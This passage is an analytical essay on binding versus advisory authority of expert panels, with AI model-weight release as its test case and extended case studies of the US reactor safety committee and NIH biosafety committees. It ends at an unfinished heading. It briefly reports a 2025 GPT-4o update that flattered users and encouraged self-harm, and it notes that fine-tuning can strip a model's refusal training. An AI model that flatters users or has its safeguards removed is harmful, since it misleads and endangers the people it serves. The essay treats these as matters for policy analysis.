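# Binding and Advisory Authority for Expert Panels over Technology Release, with AI Model Weights as the Test

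## What it means for an expert panel to bind or to advise

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government, company or other institution asks to judge a technical question before it acts. Such panels review nuclear reactors, new medicines, experiments with dangerous microbes and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models. A panel has binding authority if others must follow its ruling unless a court, or someone with a stated power to overrule the panel, sets it aside. It has advisory authority if it gives an opinion and someone else is free to decide otherwise.

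The distinction between binding and advisory authority matters most when a decision cannot be reversed. A developer that has published an AI model's weights cannot withdraw them from future users the way a regulator can withdraw a harmful drug it approved from future patients.

### Model weights and why their release is permanent

A modern AI model runs its input through a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that training sets these numbers, at great expense, and that they determine how the model behaves. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a paid API. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk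 Management Framework*, avoid the label "open source" for most such models because developers usually hold back the training data and the training pipeline.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can correct a mistake by updating the safety filters, watching how people use the model, cutting off a user or shutting the whole system down (Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). None of these measures works on a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer.

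In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compared the two. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

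Safeguards do not survive release much better. The filters that screen requests and answers on a developer's website run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the released weights. A developer can publish filters alongside the model, but a user can switch them off. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training is part of the weights, but further training on new examples, known as fine-tuning, removes it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough.

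Researchers are trying to build models that resist such tampering, with mixed results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models that developers had tried to fix after training. Methods meant to make a trained model forget what it knows have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards laborious.

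*The Open-Weight Paradox* raises a fair objection to treating this as a problem of open weights alone. Researchers stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service OpenAI sells. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the jobs customers submit and can stop selling the service, whereas no one retains the power to respond once a model's weights are released.

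A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public, so a mistaken refusal causes delay while a mistaken release is permanent. Delay still withholds the benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues count among these that outside researchers can check a developer's claims, that hospitals and others with sensitive data can run a model on their own premises, and that people defending computer networks can adapt a model to their needs. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organization Concordia AI, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

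Z.AI made that choice itself, as developers normally do today, though governments have begun to claim a role in the decision. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), for example, reports Chinese state approval for the two companies. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in mid-2025 and found no common standard for when a developer should publish weights. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published a comparable one after minimal evaluation.

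Some developers now involve a panel in release decisions. A policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 requires an ethics committee to approve the company's stronger models before their weights are released. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts by invitation. The committee's approval is binding inside the firm, but it is still the firm's own approval under a rule the firm wrote.

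### The scale of authority

"Binding" and "advisory" cover a range of arrangements, set out here from weakest to strongest. The older institutions in the table, except the company code and the planning committee, come from *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development that collects fifty mechanisms for saying no.

| Step | What the decider must do | Example |
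|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited advice | Nothing | Scientists write an open letter urging a ministry to ban a pesticide. |
| Mandatory consultation | Obtain the opinion before acting, without having to follow it | For four centuries a Catholic official, the devil's advocate, argued against each candidate for sainthood before the pope decided. |
| Comply or explain | Follow the advice or publish reasons for not doing so | A company listed in London follows the provisions of the UK's corporate governance code or tells shareholders why it has not. |
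| Hold | Wait for a limited period | A port keeps a ship outside the harbour for forty days in case it carries plague. |
| Binding ruling with an override | Carry out the ruling unless a named outsider sets it aside | An English council's planning committee refuses a building, and a government inspector can allow it on appeal. |
| Final ruling | Carry out the ruling | A jury acquits, and the state must accept it. |

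A panel's power becomes legally binding once it can impose a hold. Under comply or explain, or any weaker power, the decider can always go ahead with some delay or embarrassment, whereas going ahead despite a hold or a stronger ruling breaks a rule. A hold restricts the decider less than a refusal does because it expires, but it is just as binding while it lasts.

Override powers vary widely. An override may belong to a minister, a chief executive or a court, and it may be available for any reason or only on narrow grounds. It may also be one-way. If a head teacher can cancel a school trip that the safety committee has approved but cannot authorize one that it has refused, the committee's refusals are much stronger than its approvals. When a decision cannot be undone once carried out, the direction of the override may matter more than whether one exists.

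Even a final ruling can usually be challenged on some grounds. Courts in most legal systems can review whether a public panel followed its own procedure and stayed within its powers, without judging whether its decision was right. A panel can also have different degrees of authority over different questions, so whether it is binding often depends on the question.

### Legal force and practical effect

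A panel's step on the scale describes its legal force, meaning what the rules require others to do with its conclusions. Its practical effect on decisions is often greater or smaller than its legal force suggests.

Advice can carry great weight even when no law backs it. An official who cannot judge a technical question will usually follow the people who can, and an official who overrules published advice must answer for it if things go wrong. The adoption rate, the share of a panel's recommendations that the decider carries out, is a useful measure of this influence but can mislead. A rate of 95% might mean that the decider defers to the panel, that most of the cases were easy, or that the panel had learned to recommend only what the decider would accept. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

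The paper's example of a consultative office with real effect is the devil's advocate. A 1983 reform stripped the office of its power, and John Paul II went on to canonize more people than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined. The paper attributes this to the loss of the objector. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same reform simplified the procedure in other ways, and the pope was keen to name new saints, so the case cannot show how much the objector alone had limited canonizations.

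Binding power can be ineffective. The rules may define the trigger for review so narrowly that nothing ever meets it. An institution may appoint and pay the panel that is supposed to restrain it, or withhold information the panel needs. The holder of a power may also not use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. In the United States, a new airliner cannot carry passengers without the regulator's certificate, but the regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

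Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from cases like these that warning, auditing and recommending do not amount to control, because control requires a person who can stop the action while stopping it still makes a difference. For an irreversible decision, that means before it happens. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and the paper offers an argument with illustrations but does not test which arrangements perform better. Their definition of control is sensible, but it goes too far as a prediction about outcomes, since a decider who nearly always takes advice will stop nearly everything the advisers oppose. That decider may still reject the advice when they have most to gain by going ahead.

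### Legitimacy and accountability

Whether a panel should have the last word is a separate question from whether it would use that power well. A body has legitimacy to the extent that the people its decisions affect have reason to accept them. That reason may be the members' expertise, a fair procedure, or a democratic mandate, meaning that voters chose the members or the people who appointed them. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and can face consequences for it. A published record of who approved what supplies the explanation, but Rosenbacke and colleagues call the name "decoration" if no consequences can follow.

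The basic difficulty with a binding panel is that it moves the decision away from people whom voters can remove, courts can hold liable or a board can dismiss. If the ruling turns out badly, the minister can truthfully say that the law left no choice, and the panel's members, who often serve part-time, can return to their research without answering for the result.

An advisory panel leaves the decision with the person accountable for it, but that person can misuse the panel. They can ignore the experts, with little consequence if the advice is secret, or use the panel to present a commercial or political choice as a scientific finding.

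A decision about model weights mixes questions of fact with questions of value. Specialists are the right people to ask whether a model, after hostile fine-tuning, would help someone make a pathogen, but they have no special standing to decide how much added risk a society should accept in return for cheaper research and wider access. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that parties with different tolerance for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. The facts are uncertain too. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot establish that it is safe. A panel that insisted on proof of safety would therefore refuse every model. Any panel that approves some models has judged how much doubt is tolerable, and its expertise is not a sufficient reason to accept that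 judgment.

Accountability can also distort the judgment of the people who bear it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Members of a release panel who would be blamed for a harmful release but not for a needless refusal would have a similar reason to say no too often. The researchers and small companies who never received the model might not know what they had lost. A developer that earns money or prestige from publishing has the opposite incentive, and it remains unsettled who is responsible when somebody else modifies the weights and causes harm.

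### Five questions to put to any panel

Because formal labels reveal so little, comparing panels across industries means putting the same questions to each of them.

1. What triggers review? A panel cannot stop a project that never reaches it, so whoever decides which projects go to the panel holds a good part of its power. DeepSeek grades its own models, for example, and a model that it grades as weaker than the best open-weight rival in every area of risk does not need the committee's approval.

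2. What force does the panel's word have? The answer is a step on the scale, but it should include what happens if the panel is split, late or silent. A project that goes ahead by default after sixty days and one that waits until the panel speaks are under very different regimes.

3. Who can override the panel, on what grounds and in which direction?

4. Does anyone publish the reasons? This applies to the decider as much as to the panel. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of every override, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. Some evidence, such as how a model could help an attacker, is itself dangerous to print. Their answer is to withhold the evidence for a stated reason and period, but never the fact that a record exists.

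5. What happened when the panel and the decider disagreed? Agreement is poor evidence, because an advisory panel and a binding one look identical when everybody wants the same thing. Disagreements are rarer and tell far more, including whether the loser found a way around the result. If there has never been one, the panel's real strength is unknown, whatever its founding documents promise.

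## The reactor safety committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants in the United States. Before it can license a new one, it must have a report from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of up to fifteen specialists in fields such as reactor physics, materials and accident analysis. The Commission may reject the panel's recommendations, so in law this is only mandatory consultation, but the committee has been changing the design of American reactors since the 1950s. Congress gave the committee its present powers because of a serious and well-documented disagreement between the committee and the agency it advised.

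### How a review works

A company that wants to build a reactor applies to the NRC, whose staff check the application against the regulations and draft a safety evaluation. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a Columbia University study by Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), describes the committee's part in the review. Its subcommittees may meet to go through parts of the project while the staff are still drafting. Some projects take one or two of these meetings, but a pair of reactors in Texas took 22. Once the staff have an advanced draft, the full committee discusses it at one of its roughly ten meetings a year and issues a letter with its conclusions and any recommendations.

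The staff reply in writing, describing the changes they will make or explaining why they think none are needed. If the committee and the staff still disagree, the commissioners, whom the president appoints, decide. The statute requires only a review and a public report, but the written replies make the process work much like comply or explain. The committee also has a small power to delay a license, because the Commission cannot grant it without the report and the provision requiring the report sets no deadline.

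Bowen and colleagues see the committee's contribution as its view of the plant as a whole, whereas the staff check compliance with the regulations, often in separate specialties. Committee members work part-time, for at most 130 days a year. According to the NRC's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of the staff and reports directly to the Commission. The Commission, which receives the committee's advice, also appoints its members.

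Anyone may ask to speak at the committee's open meetings. In the four recent fiscal years for which Bowen and colleagues found figures, 55% of meetings were fully open and 7% were fully closed. The rest were partly closed to protect companies' proprietary information. In September 2025 the committee met to discuss restarting Palisades, a Michigan plant that had shut down in 2022 and had cracks in its steam generator tubes. Michigan residents called in to raise concerns. The committee judged the restart plan sound, advised the staff on the corrosion problem and committed to keep monitoring the plant.

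### The Power Reactor Development Company case

The committee began as an internal adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. The AEC set up its first reactor safety panel in 1947 and formed the present committee in 1953. It was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and it did not have to publish the committee's views.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor in Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie. Fast breeders make more nuclear fuel than they consume, and this one would be cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers had little experience with such reactors, and a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months before. The committee told the AEC in an internal report that there was "insufficient information" to assure that the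 plant could run at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the company could answer the open questions on its proposed schedule, and it recommended that the AEC expand its own breeder experiments to get the missing data.

The AEC kept the report to itself. One of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, what the advisers had concluded. The committee's members were upset about the hazard and also that the AEC hadn't told them, since the law required it to keep them informed. When they demanded the report, the AEC first argued that it was internal advice given before a decision, and later offered to hand it over if they would keep it confidential, which they refused to do. The AEC also refused to give the report to Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams.

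On 2 August 1956, after the company had agreed to run tests on the points in dispute, the AEC voted three to one to grant a construction permit, with Murray dissenting. The AEC called the permit conditional, meaning the company had to settle the safety questions before it could get an operating license.

Michigan labor unions challenged the permit. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it, ruling that the AEC could wait until the operating stage to make its definitive finding on safety. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought this unrealistic because by then the company would have spent millions and would have momentum on its side.

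The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of metal came loose inside the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The plant ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972, after the AEC declined to extend its license. The committee had reported in 1956 that nobody knew enough to give an assurance of safety, which was true regardless of what happened later. It had not predicted a meltdown, so the accident does not prove it was right.

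Congress had acted long before the accident. Senator Clinton Anderson had the Joint Committee's staff study the AEC's licensing procedures. The AEC objected to publishing the safety committee's reports because its advisers might become less candid. The staff thought it unreasonable to expect experts to alter their findings because the public could read them. At hearings in 1957, insurers and the reactor builder General Electric supported a formal role for the safety committee, though one insurance executive, Hubert Yount, feared that public controversy would discourage people from serving.

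The law passed later that year required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor and made its reports public except where they contained classified information. The AEC remained as free as before to reject the advice. Had the law been in force in 1956, the same three commissioners could have granted the same permit, but Congress, the governor and the unions could have read the committee's objection. Congress treated the affair as a failure of openness, and its remedy depends on somebody outside the agency reading the report and challenging the decision.

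### What the committee has changed

Two years after the law passed, the committee reviewed a plant planned for Piqua, Ohio, that would use an organic liquid as its coolant. It would not call the design free of undue public hazard unless the applicant added a more substantial containment system, the barrier that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. The applicant agreed. In 1964, while reviewing the Connecticut Yankee plant, the committee raised the possibility of a control rod shooting out of the core, and designers of large water-cooled reactors changed their plans to prevent it. In 1966 the committee pointed out that emergency planning had received too little thought. This criticism eventually led to minimum requirements for all plants.

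A more recent example is the small reactor designed by the American company NuScale Power. Between 2016 and 2020 the committee held 40 meetings that dealt with it and wrote 27 reports. In 2020 it concluded that the reactor was safe enough to build but listed several problems it wanted to look at again. One was boron dilution. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, which helps hold down the chain reaction, and if part of the water loses its boron, the reaction may restart after a shutdown. NuScale had changed the design to deal with this by the time it applied in 2022 to raise the power of each module from 50 to 77 megawatts, and the committee recommended approval in 2025.

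In its report for fiscal 2023, the committee stated that the NRC had carried out, or would carry out, about 85% of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part. That is a high adoption rate for a panel with no power to compel. But the figure is the committee's own count for a single year, and it includes actions the NRC had not yet taken. It also counts a request for clearer guidance the same as a demand for a stronger containment. And staff and committee members may have been meeting for months before the committee sends its formal recommendations, which gives them time to settle some of their differences first.

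The committee often recommends nothing. An early site permit approves a location before a company applies to build there, and the committee asked for action in only one of the six that the NRC has issued since 2000. In that case, at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions on passing river traffic, and the staff went back to the applicant for more analysis. Disagreements still occur. When the committee reviewed the license for two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, it made many recommendations. One concerned the uncertainty in measuring the reactor's power, and the applicant revised its documents in response. Another concerned limits on debris inside the containment building, and the staff explained why they would handle the matter differently. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that today's reviews are less dramatic and have less impact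 than the 1956 dispute.

### What the reviews cost

People in the nuclear industry have long complained that the committee slows licensing. In 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called its reviews lengthy and often redundant. Bowen and colleagues tested the complaint by measuring the time between the staff's advanced draft and the committee's letter for every new-reactor permit of three types that the NRC had issued since 2000.

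| Type of permit | Number | Wait for the committee's letter | Total licensing time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 6 | 2.4 months on average | 45 months on average | 5.3% |
| Combined license to build and operate | 8 | 2.5 months on average | 85 months on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permit (the Hermes and Hermes 2 test reactors) | 2 | 3.1 and 1.4 months | About 24 and 14 months | 12.7% and 9.8% |

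These shares are small, but they understate the burden. They leave out the subcommittee meetings held while the staff are drafting, applicants' and staff's preparation for those meetings, and the time the staff spend responding afterwards. Counting that response time brings the committee's share at Grand Gulf to between 16% and 24%. But the staff need some months to finish an evaluation anyway. For the combined licenses, the gap between the committee's letter and the final evaluation was about two months for four projects and nearly seven for the other four, and the difference was unrelated to whether the committee had asked for changes.

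The percentages are also low partly because licensing has been slow. The White House now wants the NRC to finish reviewing a reactor design within 18 months (Camacho 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). A wait of two and a half months would take up about 14% of that. The committee would have to work faster to keep its share small. The second Hermes review took less than half as long as the first, which suggests the committee can work faster when it has seen a design before.

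The cost in money is harder to estimate. The committee spent $5.4 million in fiscal 2023, nearly three-quarters of it on federal staff, and produced 22 reports. In the four years with published figures, its spending per report ranged from $183,000 to $245,000, but these averages cover both technical papers that need two meetings and complete reactor designs that need dozens. The NRC told the researchers that it does not charge the committee's costs to individual applicants and could not supply the hours its staff spend on the reviews. Applicants' spending is not public either. Bowen and colleagues think these hidden costs may equal or exceed the committee's own budget.

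Richard Meserve, who co-wrote the study, is a former NRC chairman. It also drew on interviews with current and former committee members, so its favorable assessment of the committee is unsurprising. Its figures still make it unlikely that the committee is a main cause of slow licensing.

### The narrowing since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, in May 2025. Section 4(b) directs the agency to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires and to limit its licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel and noteworthy. The order does not specify who decides what is novel.

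Since June 2025, the committee has taken up problems at operating reactors only when the Commission refers them. ACRS (2026) listed just two such referrals in January 2026, the Palisades restart and the first power increases of a new kind. The committee continued its work on new reactors, and the same list included more than a dozen designs.

The NRC next cut back the committee's review of license renewals. A reactor's first license usually lasts 40 years, and the owner can then apply for 20 more. An NRC regulation, in the version current in June 2026 (eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*), requires every renewal application to go to the committee. In the summer of 2025 the NRC exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, citing the executive order. Bowen and colleagues call it bad practice for an agency to keep exempting itself from its own regulations,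 but they agree with the aim. The NRC had approved 89 renewals by July 2025, and such a familiar procedure seldom raises new issues. Bowen and colleagues would have the committee review a renewal only if someone identifies a reason to, and would let the committee make the final decision on whether there is one.

The NRC changed the regulation itself in November 2026. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the agency's announcement as republished by Newsroom America, quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying that the reform focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal stage unless the public submits significant adverse comments.

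*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors that welcomes the rule, reports that it ends the automatic review of renewals and the committee's freedom to open general safety studies without the Commission's approval. The rule also limits the committee's reports to reactor structures, systems and components that matter for safety. This excludes emergency planning outside the plant, the subject on which the committee's 1966 warning led to national requirements. Comments are open until 17 December 2026, and the rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027.

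The rule would save a modest amount on renewals, the part that has drawn most attention. Gayed reports estimates that each renewal would take 87.5 fewer hours of review and $23,000 less in travel, which comes to about 7,400 hours for the 85 renewals that the NRC expects. Ending the committee's three-yearly reviews of the agency's safety research would save about ten times as much.

Congress put the committee's duty to review applications for new reactors in a statute, so no executive order or NRC rule can remove it. But a House bill would scale the committee down, according to *Democrats sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of new nuclear reactors* (Patteson, July 2026). Bowen and colleagues had already argued against earlier bills that would have let the NRC choose which applications the committee sees. The commissioners do not have the committee's range of technical knowledge,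 so they would rely on their staff, who may prefer that nobody check their work. Trump also fired one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and others have told Congress that they worry about being next. The White House could therefore in practice make a choice that the law gives to the commissioners.

The White House also affects how openly the committee works. Under another executive order, from February 2025, the NRC can publish a significant draft rule only after White House officials have agreed to it, and Camacho reports that the president decides if they cannot agree. The committee has to review proposed safety standards as well as reactors, and is expected by law to do so mostly in public. NRC's *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* records that the committee changed its subcommittee procedures to fit the order. In ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety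 Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter about the largest rewrite of the regulations in decades, the committee says it drew on several closed subcommittee sessions. That September, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to Nieh asking for the committee's letters on all the changes and the staff's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). This was how Congress intended the committee's advice to be used in 1957, though the meetings behind it had become less open.

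### Does the agenda matter more than binding force?

The committee's history is good evidence that what a panel gets to review matters more than whether its conclusions are binding. Nearly every attempt to change the committee since 1957 has concerned what it reviews. At first the AEC understood the law to require a review of every change to a permit or license, however small, and in 1962 Congress let the agency decide which changes the committee should see. In 1974 the AEC asked for the same discretion over applications for new reactors. A year later the newly created NRC proposed instead that the committee choose for itself, and the committee's members unanimously agreed. Congress passed neither proposal. The current dispute is also about who decides what the committee reviews.

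In 1962, William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, wanted the committee to be free to skip routine cases, which would have saved his company work, but he thought the committee itself should decide which cases to skip. If the staff could decide when an outside check was necessary, he argued, people would have reason to doubt that it was a check at all.

Efficiency is a good reason for the committee to review less. Its members are part-time, and reviewing a familiar design takes time they could spend on a reactor cooled by molten salt. Bowen and colleagues, for example, doubt that reviewing another reactor of the same design at Vogtle would add anything. After the first eight renewals, the committee itself cut the time that staff and applicants spent with it on later ones by two-thirds. But reviewing less does not require the NRC to choose which cases the committee reviews. The 1975 proposal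 would have let the committee drop the same routine work and still take up a case that it did not consider routine, even if the NRC did.

The 1956 case shows the limits of the argument. The committee reviewed the application and reached a clear conclusion, but the AEC granted the permit anyway. A guaranteed place on the agenda would have made no difference, and publication might have changed one or two votes at most. Only a power to refuse or delay the permit would certainly have stopped it. A guaranteed place on the agenda is enough when the agency usually listens, as the NRC did in 2023, but not when it badly wants the project, which is also when it has the most reason to keep the case from the panel.

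Making the panel's decisions binding would not remove that second problem and could make it worse. An agency that can ignore advice loses little by asking for it, but if the committee could refuse a license, the agency would have far more reason to classify an awkward application as routine. A binding panel therefore needs control of its own agenda, or a trigger for review that the agency cannot adjust, even more than an advisory panel does.

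A committee that only advises can be enough for reactor licensing because the regulator has later chances to intervene. The AEC could attach conditions to the Michigan permit, withhold the operating license and, in 1972, decline to extend it. NuScale had to return for a second approval and fixed its design first. A developer that publishes a model's weights against its advisers' recommendation needs no later approval.

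## Institutional biosafety committees, whose approval is required before work starts

An institutional biosafety committee has more power than the reactor committee, whose objections to a license the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can override. American universities and research hospitals that take federal money for genetic engineering must each have a biosafety committee, and their scientists cannot start altering a dangerous virus until it approves. The committee's authority comes from a condition of research grants, so it binds only the institutions that take the money.

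### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some of them worried about this recombinant DNA, because nobody knew whether a common bacterium carrying, say, the genes of a tumor virus could infect a laboratory worker. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 well over a hundred people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under physical and biological containment that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

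The guidelines left much of the checking to the institutions. NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*, the summary of a 2001 conference, describes biosafety committees as the cornerstone of institutional oversight. Most members of a typical early committee worked for the university or medical school, so they were largely reviewing their own colleagues' work.

Today a committee needs at least five members who together can judge the risks of the research. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members may not take part in reviewing a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

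### Authority that comes with the money

In the current edition of the guidelines, NIH (2024) makes compliance a condition of its funding for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. If NIH supports one such project at a university, every other such project there must follow the rules, including those funded by a company or charity. An institution that breaks the rules can lose NIH money for the offending project and for all its other recombinant research. NIH can also require its own advance approval for every such project there.

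Skipping the committee is not in itself a crime, but rules with the force of law sometimes cover the same work. Boston University's *Approval of Research Projects* lists the city's regulations on recombinant DNA alongside the NIH guidelines. Anyone in the country who handles certain listed pathogens and toxins must also follow the federal select agent regulations, regardless of who funds the work.

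A penalty that falls on the whole institution gives colleagues a reason to be strict with each other, since a geneticist could lose a grant over a virologist's carelessness. It also makes the heaviest sanction, cutting off a university's funding, awkward for NIH to use, because that would stop a lot of harmless research.

The NIH guidelines do not bind a company or private institute that receives no NIH support for recombinant research, although NIH encourages it to follow them voluntarily. The main exception is for trials in people, where the guidelines apply if an institution that developed the material with NIH funds takes part. Research that NIH supports abroad must follow the host country's rules, or go through an NIH-approved committee if the country has none. Authority that depends on government funding would have little effect on an AI developer funded by private investment.

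### Which experiments need approval

The guidelines sort experiments into six categories.

| Section | What must happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the committee both approve before work starts | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, where it does not acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control |
| III-B | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee both approve before work starts | Cloning the gene for a toxin as potent as botulinum |
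| III-C | The committee at the clinical site approves, as do all the other responsible authorities | Putting engineered genes into human volunteers |
| III-D | The committee approves before work starts | Modifying a virus that causes human disease |
| III-E | The researcher registers the work with the committee on starting it, and the committee reviews it afterwards | Growing cells that contain no more than two-thirds of a virus's genome |
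| III-F | Nothing | Copying a DNA sequence exactly as it occurs in one natural source |

For the III-A experiments, NIH must also publish the proposal and take public comments for at least 15 days. NIH's approval does not replace the committee's, so either body can stop the work.

Researchers make the initial risk assessment and decide whether their own experiment belongs in III-E. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore, biosafety staff then check the category of each registration. A researcher could still misclassify a project or fail to register it, but neither the researcher nor the university can rewrite the categories. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, has just narrowed the list of matters that go to its own advisers.

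The committee examines the proposed containment, the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training, and it approves projects that conform to the guidelines. Containment is the combination of equipment, building design and working practices that keeps an organism from escaping, and it is graded from biosafety level 1 to level 4. Committees set the level themselves for some experiments, including many with animals, but they generally need NIH's consent to go below a level that the guidelines specify. If the guidelines do not cover an experiment, the committee may not authorize it until NIH has decided on the containment.

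Funders mostly decide whether an experiment is worth doing, a judgment that depends on values as well as expertise. Because institutional biosafety committees are not asked to make that judgment, their binding power is easier to justify.

### One registration, from request to vote

NIH has biosafety committees for its own laboratories. Minutes for its main Bethesda campus show that ten members, two of them from outside the institution, met by video on 1 April 2026 (NIH, 2026).

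One of the registrations came from Jizhong Zou, whose group works with human stem cells. The group uses commercial lentiviruses that insert genes into a cell's DNA but cannot copy themselves. In 2011 the committee had approved the work at a standard between biosafety levels 2 and 3, and Zou now asked to lower it to level 2.

Two members had reviewed the request. The debate was about the Yamanaka factors, a set of genes that can turn ordinary cells into stem cells and can also promote cancer. The argument for keeping the stricter standard was that a virus carrying these genes, even in its safer modern form, could be dangerous to a worker it infected. A reviewer pointed out that the leaflet from the manufacturer, Sigma-Aldrich, recommended level 2. The committee settled on level 2 and voted six to one, with the chair abstaining, to apply that level to all future requests with the same combination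 of virus and genes. It also agreed that nobody was likely to misuse the results and that no member had a conflict of interest, then approved the registration unanimously.

The vote set a precedent, although the word "registration" suggests something more limited. A supplier's leaflet is weak support for a rule about future cases, but the members may have had better reasons than those in the minutes, which also omit the dissenter's reasons. The committee did not relax its standards for lentiviruses in general, and it approved three other lentivirus projects at the stricter level that same afternoon.

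### Do the committees ever refuse?

In 97 minutes, the Bethesda committee approved all 11 registrations and all 5 amendments that it considered individually. It approved half as written and half subject to minor corrections, such as supplying the right map of a piece of DNA. In three cases it accepted less containment than an earlier approval or the researcher's own form had specified, and the minutes record no case in which it required more. It also confirmed, without discussion, 18 registrations that the biosafety officer had provisionally approved, several of which only consolidated old approvals.

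One meeting of one committee is too little evidence for a refusal rate, and a low rate would be hard to interpret anyway. Boston University's committee can approve a project, approve it conditionally, defer it or withhold approval. It defers projects that need major changes, so a researcher with a bad plan will often revise it without being refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues' preferred measure, the number of decisions that change after a challenge, would be more informative than a count of refusals. By that measure the April meeting still looks mild, since the changes were mostly clerical.

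The harsher criticism comes from people who work with the committees. ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, sent NIH a letter in March with anonymous comments from its surveys. One respondent described "wildly different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution, and nine others endorsed the comment. Another feared administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. A third wanted outside regulators to sign off before work resumes after a serious breach, so that managers could not override their own safety officer.

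These are the opinions of a profession that would gain standing and resources if NIH acted on them, and the letter does not measure how often any of this happens. They still deserve some weight because biosafety officers see how committees work from the inside. The officers mainly complain that the committees are too weak within their own institutions. Several respondents asked NIH to give the committees the same status as the boards that review research on people and animals.

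The rules partly justify the concern about reviewing colleagues. Members must stay out of projects in which they have a stake, but they may vote on a project from a neighboring laboratory. The requirement for two outside members does not guarantee that either attends. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore, five members make a quorum, and if none of them is an outside member, the chair can choose whether to postpone the decision.

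According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must post online the minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025. Previously, they had to provide minutes only on request. The change should produce better evidence, because anyone can now count how often committees across the country defer projects, raise containment levels or record a dissent.

### Can a university president overrule a refusal?

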